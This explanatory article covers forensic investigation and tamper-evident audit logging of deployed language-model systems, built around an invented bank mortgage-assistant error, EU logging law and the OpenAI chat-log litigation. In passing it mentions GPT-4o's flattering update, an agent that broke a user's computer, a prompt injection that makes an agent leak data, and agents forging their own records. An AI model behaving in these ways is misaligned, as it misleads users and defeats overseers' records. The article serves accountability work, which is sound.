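# Auditing and reproducing AI model failures to assign fault and protect users

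## What an investigation of an AI failure has to establish

When an AI system harms or misleads someone, investigators have to establish what the system did, why it did it and who should be held responsible for the damage. Banks, airlines and hospitals now serve customers with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some also let the models work as agents, which can operate other software to send an email, query a database or make a payment. Investigators of these systems' failures borrow from digital forensics, air-accident inquiries and the law of negligence, but they face two difficulties that seldom occur together in those fields. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the company that runs the model can change it without notice between the failure and the inquiry.

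The event under investigation is usually called an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act require that harm has occurred. The wider definition is more useful to an investigator because a wrong answer has the same causes whether or not someone catches it in time.

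### An invented case

In an invented case, a bank runs an assistant on its website that answers questions about mortgages. The bank pays for a hosted language model, which it did not train and which an outside company runs on its own computers. A self-employed customer with eighteen months of accounts asks whether she qualifies for a particular mortgage, and the assistant replies with a plain yes. She pays a non-refundable application fee. Two weeks later the bank's underwriters, the staff who decide on loans, turn her down because the bank now requires two years of accounts, and she complains.

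A first look inside the bank reveals three possible causes. The policy documents that the assistant searches still include the old rule, which required only one year of accounts. Earlier in the week of the conversation, a product manager had edited the assistant's standing instructions to require direct answers. And a loan officer had skipped the review of the reply that the bank's procedure required before the bank took any fee.

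### Three questions, and why one answer does not settle the next

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides reconstruction into what the system did, why it did so, and who or what is responsible. To establish what the system did, the bank has to recover the exact question, the exact reply, the passages that the search returned and the instructions in force at that minute. If the customer never typed how long she had been in business, the reply was wrong in a different way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a very similar scenario about a mortgage assistant named BankGPT, in which the bank also needs to know who approved the deployment and whether anyone made an emergency fix. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files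 and email threads. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a study of an open-source personal assistant, identifies the central problem with agents as separating what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

Suppose the bank recovers all the records and they confirm all three suspicions: the search returned the old rule, the new instruction was in force, and no review took place. The cause would still be uncertain. The model might have produced a yes even with the current rule in its input. Without the new instruction, it might have added a warning to wait for a loan officer, and she might have waited. OpenAI was in a comparable position in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The change in behavior was obvious, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal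 and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not, even to OpenAI. The company's best account was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

Suppose tests do settle the cause. The reply changes to no when the document collection contains the current rule, but stays yes when the old instructions are restored and the old rule is left in place. The outdated page therefore caused the yes, but whether anyone is at fault remains open, because fault requires that somebody breached a duty and that the breach helped cause the harm. A contractor may have ignored a failed update for months, or the bank may never have given anyone the job of keeping the page current, which would be a different breach by different people. The loan officer breached a duty by skipping the review, but if the officer would have checked the reply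 against the same outdated page, the review would have changed nothing. Authority is a separate matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes causal attribution, which concerns the agent that brought about an outcome, from principal attribution, which concerns the person or body that authorised the action. The product manager authorised the new instruction whether or not it had any effect on this customer.

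Some institutions deliberately avoid assigning fault. Under the rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (2022), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigators determine the facts and one or more probable causes but do not try to determine liability or blame.

Conversely, courts can settle responsibility while the technical cause remains unknown. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had given wrong advice that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the same website ruled that out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong advice. The tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,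 and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

In a 2026 judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed any specialist training. The company argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had produced the answer. The court still treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had enough control over the chatbot. As evidence of that control, the court cited how easily the company had stopped the false answers once it tried.

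Neither decision carries great weight as precedent. The Hamm court allowed a further appeal, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, found no similar decision yet in the United States. The Hamm order forbids a repetition and awards 260 euros in warning costs but no damages, so it addresses a narrower question than fault. *Moffatt* is closer to the mortgage case and shows which causal finding a claimant needs. The tribunal found that the chatbot's advice led Jake Moffatt to buy the tickets, but it didn't decide which part of the system caused that advice. The bank's customer may likewise get her fee back without anyone explaining what caused the reply. The bank still needs that explanation to know what to repair and whether it can recover the money from a supplier.

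### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, which includes the standing instructions, any retrieved documents, the customer's question and the part of the reply already generated. Software converts the scores into probabilities and samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process for each remaining token in the reply.

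A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are three candidates for the first word of the reply to the bank's customer: "Yes" with a score of 2, "Possibly" with 1 and "No" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "Yes" rises to 87% and "No" falls below 2%. At 2, "No" rises to 19%. When an engineer sets the temperature to zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of choosing at random.

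The customer's saved transcript therefore records one random draw from many possible replies. With these scores and a temperature of 1, about nine in a hundred customers who asked the identical question would have received a reply that began with the correct "No". The first word also affects the rest of the reply, because the model computes every later score from text that includes it. After "Yes", the probable continuations are reasons why she qualifies. The same computation produces true and false replies, which read equally fluently, and no step checks the finished sentence against the bank's rules.

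### The parts that can fail

The model is only one part of the system the customer used. The table lists the parts of a deployed system and one way each could have produced the wrong answer about the mortgage or let it through.

| Part | What it does | A possible failure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that turn the text so far into scores for the next token | The model misapplies a rule that is current and present in its input |
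| Sampling settings | Temperature and other limits on the draw | A high temperature makes a rare wrong answer more frequent |
| Serving software | Runs the model for many customers at once and routes their requests | A request reaches a different model version from the one the bank tested |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's message | The demand for direct answers removes a useful warning |
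| Retrieval store | A searchable collection of documents that supplies passages to the model's input | The search returns the old rule |
| Harness | The software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its memory | It cuts a long policy page short, just before the line on self-employed applicants |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can call, such as an affordability calculator | The calculator fails to respond, and the model produces an answer without it |
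| Human reviewers | Staff who check an output before it takes effect | The loan officer skips the check |

Several of these failures have real counterparts. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI traced to a change in the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues also describe an agent that had access to a user's computer and altered the system until it no longer worked. They warn against looking for a single culprit, since incidents arise from a chain of causes. If a web page with hidden malicious instructions gets an agent to leak private data, the page and the lack of any filter on what the agent reads are both causes.

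In the Hamm case, both sides agreed that the website texts in the chatbot's database contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications, so a database without errors does not guarantee true answers. The company fixed the problem by instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. Because such a filter blocks a false answer regardless of its cause, the success of the fix is not evidence of what caused the problem.

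### The parties and what each can reach

The provider is the company that trains a model or serves it to others. The deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. Here the deployer is the bank, which writes the system prompt, fills the retrieval store and employs the loan officer. The user is the person who converses with the system, here the customer. A regulator supervises the deployer or the provider on the public's behalf and may demand an explanation from either. A court decides a dispute between particular parties on the evidence before it. There is often also a contractor between the provider and the deployer. The company in the Hamm case, for example, told the court that an outside firm had developed and configured its chatbot.

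The conclusions an investigator can reach depend heavily on access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's weights and the data and settings used to train it. Usually only the provider has this. Grey-box access covers deployment records, such as logs, prompts and the retrieval store, but not the weights. It is the most common level in practice, and the one a deployer like the bank normally has. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, which is all the customer has and often all a regulator has at the start.

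The levels describe what an investigator has access to, regardless of the investigator's role. Real access is uneven, and someone may have the logs but not the system prompt. Terms also vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box" for documents about training and deployment, which fall partly under white-box and partly under grey-box access.

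### Audits, monitoring and investigations

Auditors assess before release whether a system is fit for use, but they can test only the failures they think of, under conditions they control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behaviour changes. Even a flawless audit of the mortgage assistant in January would not have covered the later edit to the system prompt or a rule that went out of date in the spring. Audits and investigations can overlap, however, since Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews.

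Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. Automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs for signs of trouble, and staff separate real alarms from false ones. An investigation examines one event after it has happened. Its findings have to withstand a challenge from a party with an interest in refuting them, so it needs stronger evidence than ordinary debugging does.

People, rather than automated monitors, often give the first warning of a failure. They reported 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. A filter for dangerous content would not catch a polite, fluent but wrong "yes" to a question about a mortgage, so the bank learns of the error from the customer's complaint. By then more than two weeks have passed, and investigators have only what the bank and its provider happened to keep.

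## Deciding what to record and making tampering visible

How much the bank can establish after the complaint depends on what its engineers chose to record months before the customer typed her question. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies using language models keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what was changed in a system, when, and who authorised it. They want the record to be tamper-evident, so that a later alteration leaves a mismatch an auditor can detect. Companies already keep documents that contain some of this information. A model card describes a model at release and soon goes out of date. Experiment-tracking tools record settings and test scores in detail, but usually omit who approved a change and why.

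### What to log at each stage

A company that trains its own models starts the trail by recording the source and licence of each part of the training data, how the data was filtered, and enough detail to repeat the training run. The bank can't write those entries, so its trail starts when it selects a base model. Ojewale and colleagues want it to record the model's name and version, how it accesses the model, any licence restrictions, the intended and excluded uses, and the person who will own the system in production. They treat the selection itself as a commitment because the bank takes on the model's limitations and depends on a supplier who may change it later.

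The next stage is adaptation. A company can fine-tune a model, which means training it further so that its weights change, or it can leave the weights alone and adjust the prompts, retrieval store, tools and filters around them. In both cases, the framework requires an identifier for each version and a name and time for each change. Two of the three suspected causes in the mortgage case arose at this stage. If the bank had versioned its policy pages and system prompt, an investigator could list the pages the assistant was searching on the day of the conversation and see who had last edited the prompt.

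Evaluation entries cover what the bank tested, which cases it used, and which limitations it knew about when it signed off. Gaps in these entries are also useful, because if none of the test questions came from a self-employed applicant, the bank can't later claim that it had checked the assistant on this point. The entries should also include the decision to release the assistant, the name of the person who authorised it, the intended scope and any conditions.

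Deployment entries link the approved version to the system that ran. They record when and where it went live, the prompts, sampling settings and retrieval settings in use, and who could change the system or roll it back. They also show how widely a release had been rolled out, so an investigator can tell whether the customer was in a small pilot or the full launch.

Once the system is running, the trail records usage data, periodic checks, complaints and the response to each complaint: who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. Ojewale and colleagues also want companies to link a model's outputs to the human decisions that followed. They give the example of NoteAssist, an invented hospital assistant that drafts notes after a patient's visit. If the hospital finds a cluster of cases in which abnormal test results were followed up late, it needs to know how often clinicians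 accepted the drafts almost unedited. The bank needs the same kind of link between its assistant's reply and the loan officer's review.

### Why approvals belong in the same record

The framework records three kinds of human decision alongside these technical events. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person who decided and gives the reason, the systems concerned, any limits and the supporting documents.

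Recording decisions in the same sequence as technical changes lets an investigator see the order of events. Suppose the bank's configuration system shows that the system prompt was edited on a Tuesday, and a folder of signed forms contains an approval for the edit. Each record looks regular on its own, but a single timeline would show that the approval dates from Friday, a day after the customer's conversation. Recording waivers is even more important for assigning fault. If a manager had suspended the loan officers' checks for a month to clear a backlog, the customer would have received the same unreviewed reply, but the manager would be responsible for it instead of the loan officer.

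A company can also require entries to follow the sequence. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stricter profiles for particular sectors, under which a deployment entry is valid only if a matching approval comes before it.

### Emitters, a store and an auditor's interface

Their architecture has three layers. One consists of emitters, small pieces of code that attach to a company's existing tools and write an entry whenever something relevant happens. In the group's demonstration Python library, one emitter attaches to a training program, another sits in the web server in front of the model, and a command-line tool prompts managers for the details of an approval or waiver. All emitters use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can link an entry from the training team to one from the operations team.

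The entries go into an append-only store, where software can add entries but should never edit or delete them. Auditors use an interface to check the store's integrity, filter entries by deployment and date, compare two releases, and export a limited set of entries as evidence. The store can also log these exports, leaving a record of who inspected what.

Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra load as modest but give no measurements. The demonstration's web-server emitter records a fingerprint of each request and reply, the response time and, if the operator chooses, a short preview. The design leaves the full text to separate internal logs with tighter access controls, which is a more serious limitation for the mortgage case. The bank could use this kind of audit trail to establish which version of the assistant was live, but it would need those other logs to find out what the customer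 asked.

### One model call, field by field

The table shows a record detailed enough to reconstruct the customer's conversation. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry at the bank | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled prompt | The complete text sent to the model: system prompt version 41, three policy passages and the customer's message | Whether she stated that she had eighteen months of accounts, and whether the harness cut a passage short |
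| Model identifier | The exact dated version that the provider reported with the reply | Whether the model on offer today is the one that answered her |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, replies limited to 400 tokens | Which settings to use when testing whether "yes" was a typical reply or a rare one |
| Retrieved passages | "Self-employed applicants", version 6, ranked first; version 7 had replaced it on 1 April | Whether the model received the old rule, and which update failed |
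| Tool calls | Affordability calculator: no call | Whether a missing or wrong calculation could have contributed |
| Output | The full reply, before and after filtering | Whether the customer saw what the model produced |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Which instructions were in force, and whether the reply came before the fee |
| Responsible owner | Head of digital mortgages; last prompt edit by a product manager on 12 May | Whom to interview, and whose duties to examine |

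The assembled prompt is the most valuable of these fields and the most often missing. Many systems store only the customer's message, the name of a prompt template and a list of document numbers, assuming that an engineer can reassemble the prompt later. That works only if the bank also kept the exact version of the harness that assembled it. If the harness dropped the last lines of a long page, a reconstruction without that version could include a sentence the model never received.

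Two other entries are easy to get wrong. Providers often offer a model under a general name and later move that name to a newer version, so the bank should store the specific version returned with the reply. The bank still relies on the provider to report that version correctly. The calculator entry should read "no call" instead of being blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody logged the calculator.

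An agent needs a record like this for every step. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with seven types of entry: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to another agent, escalations to a human, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. Each tool response refers to the call that produced it. If the contents are available somewhere, an investigator can then tell whether the tool returned bad data or the agent misused good data.

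### How an altered entry shows up

Suppose someone at the bank wants to hide who edited the system prompt. The standard protection relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues and Sharif both use, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the input produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

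In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. If $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_n = H(e_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

where the bars mean that the software joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The software must also write the same content in exactly the same way each time, since an extra space would change the hash. For this reason Sharif prescribes one standard way of ordering and formatting the fields.

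Suppose entry 501 names the product manager as the editor of the system prompt, and someone replaces that name with a contractor's. An auditor who recomputes $h_{501}$ gets a value that differs from the stored one. The forger can overwrite the stored value too, but $h_{502}$ was computed from the old $h_{501}$, so the mismatch moves to entry 502. To hide the change, the forger has to overwrite the stored value for every later entry as well.

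An administrator with full control of the store can quickly rewrite the whole chain from entry 501 onwards, and the forged chain will pass every check. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a genuine hash from after the altered entry. If the bank sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every midnight, the administrator can't produce a false history that leads to the same hash. For more sensitive deployments, Sharif recommends a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs a hash together with the time and never sees the content. Entries made since the last hash was sent out can still be changed without detection.

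A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that its newest entries have been deleted, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can rule out such truncation by recomputing the chain, but the auditor also needs the latest hash or the total number of entries from another source. In Sharif's format, every session should end with a closing record that includes the number of entries, so an auditor can see when that record is missing.

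Digital signatures make forgery harder still. The software that writes an entry signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An administrator who controls the storage but not the private key can't sign a replacement entry. The protection therefore depends on who holds the key. Sharif allows agents with weak or no identity checks to write their own records, but recommends a separate recorder for other agents, such as a gateway that all of an agent's traffic passes through. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft format, likewise has the log's operator sign the entries so that an agent can't forge its own records.

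Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything. That is a fair argument if the concern is omissions by the agent. But in the mortgage case the complaint is against the bank, which would own both the assistant and the gateway. A key that the bank controls does little to reassure the customer unless an outsider also holds the hashes.

### Proving one entry among a million

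To show that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the latest trusted hash, which may mean hundreds of thousands of steps. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining the hashes in pairs. With four entries,

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

An outside auditor needs to hold only the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the bank gives the auditor the entry, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3$ from the entry, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. If anyone has changed even one character of entry 3, the result won't match the root.

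Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, entries, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The bank could show a court the record of this customer's conversation and prove that it belonged to the sealed log without revealing any other customer's record. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses the same construction to seal signed commands between machines, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the root.

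### What an intact log cannot prove

These methods protect an entry after it is written, but they can't show that it was true when written. If the search software labels a passage "version 7" while serving the text of version 6, the chain will preserve the wrong label. If a loan officer clicks "reviewed" without reading the reply, the chain will preserve that false entry too. Signatures don't help, because the software or the officer would sign the false entry with a valid key.

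An unbroken chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. If the product manager can edit the system prompt through an administration page that has no emitter, the edit leaves no entry in the log and no gap in the chain. Du and Chen state that, in general, an auditor who works only from the record can't see influence that travels outside the recorded channel. The bank can reduce the problem by comparing its log with records that others keep. For example, the provider's bill gives a separate count of model calls, and a count higher than the bank's own suggests that some calls went unlogged.

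Recording when each log entry was written can supply some of the missing evidence. In the August 2026 revision of his draft, Sharif added a field that states whether the software wrote an entry before, during or after the action. He points out that a log written only afterwards is no evidence that a check ever stopped anything. For systems in the EU's high-risk category, the revised draft requires authorisation to be recorded before any action that moves money. If the bank's payment software had been unable to take the application fee until the log contained the loan officer's approval, nobody could have accidentally skipped the approval step, though careless approvals would still have got through.

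Finally, as Ojewale and colleagues say plainly, an audit trail establishes the order of events and not causation.

### The European logging duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

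The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds an assistant on a hosted model could therefore be the assistant's provider, even though another company supplies the model.

None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Legislators said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists both the Act and the amendment as in force. This is easy to misread, because a regulation can be in force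 while some of its articles don't yet apply. Du and Chen describe the logging obligation as already in force, and the August revision of Sharif's draft still gives the old date.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Union's explanatory text, the relevant date is when the first unit of the same type and model went on the market. A bank that launched a credit-scoring system in 2026 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. A system's exemption may depend largely on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant design change. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where the product's own safety law already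 gives equivalent protection.

It is uncertain whether the mortgage assistant is high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III includes credit assessment. An assistant that only explains the bank's products would probably fall outside that category. One that tells a particular applicant whether she qualifies comes closer to it, even if the underwriters make the decision. If the bank concludes that an assistant covered by Annex III poses no significant risk, it must write down its reasoning before launch, and the national authority can ask to see that reasoning.

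### Principles and draft standards

Beyond legal requirements, experts from companies, universities and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 named auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a task and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should build agents that log their inputs, tool calls and parameters, outputs, and reasoning, including rejected plans. They should also let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the records consistent across companies.

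The list goes further than Article 12, particularly by including the agent's reasoning. Investigators should treat that reasoning with care, because a model's written reasoning may not match what actually produced its answer. The principle is voluntary and sets no common format for the records.

International and European standards bodies are working on common requirements for logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use with a risk-management system. What a company logs will therefore depend partly on the risks it has identified. A bank that never listed outdated policy pages as a risk, for example, might not keep document versions. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text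 had reached its final draft and that a separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard, and its *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international text. If both dates hold, companies will have about half a year to adapt before the first European duties begin.

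Sharif's format has a much weaker status. It is a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission that is not on any route to publication. The draft also contains errors that matter for anyone using it for compliance. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, when that standard is about logging, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

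Several other proposals compete with it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format for an agent's message exchanges. Another draft on the IETF site argues that existing audit methods often record isolated events without connecting them to what the user wanted and whom the agent delegated to. Someone investigating an agent's mistake needs that connection, but no agreed format supplies it yet.

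For ordinary engineering purposes, many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for collecting data about running software. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for fields such as the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the number of tokens. Shared names make it much easier to combine records from different suppliers. But recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, and the conventions include no hash chain or signatures, so a company that adopts them still has to add the text and the protection against tampering itself.

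### What logging costs

Logging a simple chatbot takes little storage. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens occupies about 32 kilobytes, and a million such prompts fill 32 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone holds. Agents need more storage because the harness usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and its history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the prompts for that one task add up to about 40 megabytes. The bank can cut this to around 0.4 megabytes by storing each new piece of text once and referring to it by its hash, as long as it also records the order in which the pieces went into each prompt.

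Searching the logs may be harder than keeping them. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of records, too many for anyone to read, and they call for tools to summarise them and pick out anomalies. When a model works with search systems and other software, those tools also have to match entries from components that may use different formats.

Full records also expose information that companies want to protect. The assembled prompt contains the bank's standing instructions and internal policies, and the provider may regard its training data and safety filters as trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its logs publish a signed reference to an entry, with hashes and a few harmless details such as the model version. If a court later orders the company to produce the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Until then,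 the investigator knows only that some document exists. Customers' privacy also limits what the bank may keep and who may read it.

Privacy protection can also leave a log almost useless for reconstruction. Sharif's format requires the audit record to store inputs and outputs only as hashes. A company may keep the originals in a separate system but doesn't have to. If the bank kept only the hashes, it could prove that the assistant sent the customer some reply at 14:32 on 14 May and that nobody had altered the entry since, but it could not recover her question or the passage about self-employed applicants. If she had saved an exact copy of the reply, the bank could confirm that the copy was genuine, though a stray line break from copying and pasting would prevent a match.

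A bank could still argue that such a log of times, versions and hashes satisfies the law, because Article 12 sets purposes for logging but lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems. The bank could inexpensively test whether these records are sufficient by picking a past conversation at random and asking an engineer who never worked on the assistant to rebuild the exact prompt from them alone.

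## Deciding how long to keep users' conversations and who may read them

A bank engineer who can rebuild the exact prompt can also read whatever the customer typed. People asking about a mortgage may mention their debts, a divorce or an illness that kept them out of work, so a log that could show that the bank misled a customer also exposes her private information. The bank can't know in advance who will complain, so it would have to keep everyone's conversations. Old chats can also be used against the person who complains. When a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

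How much an investigator has to read depends on the question. To deal with one complaint, the bank needs to read only one conversation, and the customer will usually want it to. To find out how many other self-employed applicants got the same wrong answer, the bank has to search the conversations of people who never complained. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI concerned this second kind of search, on a far larger scale.

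### The order to stop deleting

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete some of these chats and that privacy laws in many countries gave them that right. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the Southern District of New York nevertheless ordered the company on 13 May to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

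Until then, OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended that promise for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most businesses using the company's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans.

District Judge Sidney Stein refused to narrow the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Deletion can remove the evidence in dispute, but an ordinary wish for privacy explains most deletions at least as well as concern about copyright does.

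The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to store what it had saved between April and September, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts the parties had agreed on, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

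### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

By then the parties were arguing about who could read the logs. The news organisations had first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. In October 2025 they demanded that OpenAI hand over the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it for keywords and short runs of consecutive words (n-grams) from the plaintiffs' articles, and to hand over only the matches. Automated labels would show what people used ChatGPT for in the remaining conversations, without anyone reading them. By the plaintiffs' estimates, 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would match, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

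Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details, and in December she declined to reconsider. According to the court filing in which OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, she accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere, but thought that the small share of logs involved, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected users well enough. She also held that conversations unrelated to the news were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Similarly, the bank can find the customers its assistant misled by searching for wrong answers, but to say how often the assistant went wrong, the bank also has to know how many similar questions the assistant answered correctly.

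OpenAI replied that the users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. Nobody had asked or notified them, which Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) also criticized. OpenAI added that its de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not medical details or a confidential trading strategy. The remaining text can also reveal who wrote it. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of the users from her queries. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats.

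Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He thought people who had voluntarily given their conversations to a company that stores them in the normal course of business had a weaker privacy claim than people whose calls the authorities had wiretapped. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI's proposal still seems the better one for the bank to follow in its search, at least as a first step. The bank can count the matches and read only those, then widen the search if the count depends on its choice of keywords.

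The first delivery, made in December while the appeal was pending, was of little use because OpenAI's automated tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over 900 per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling", according to MLex's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

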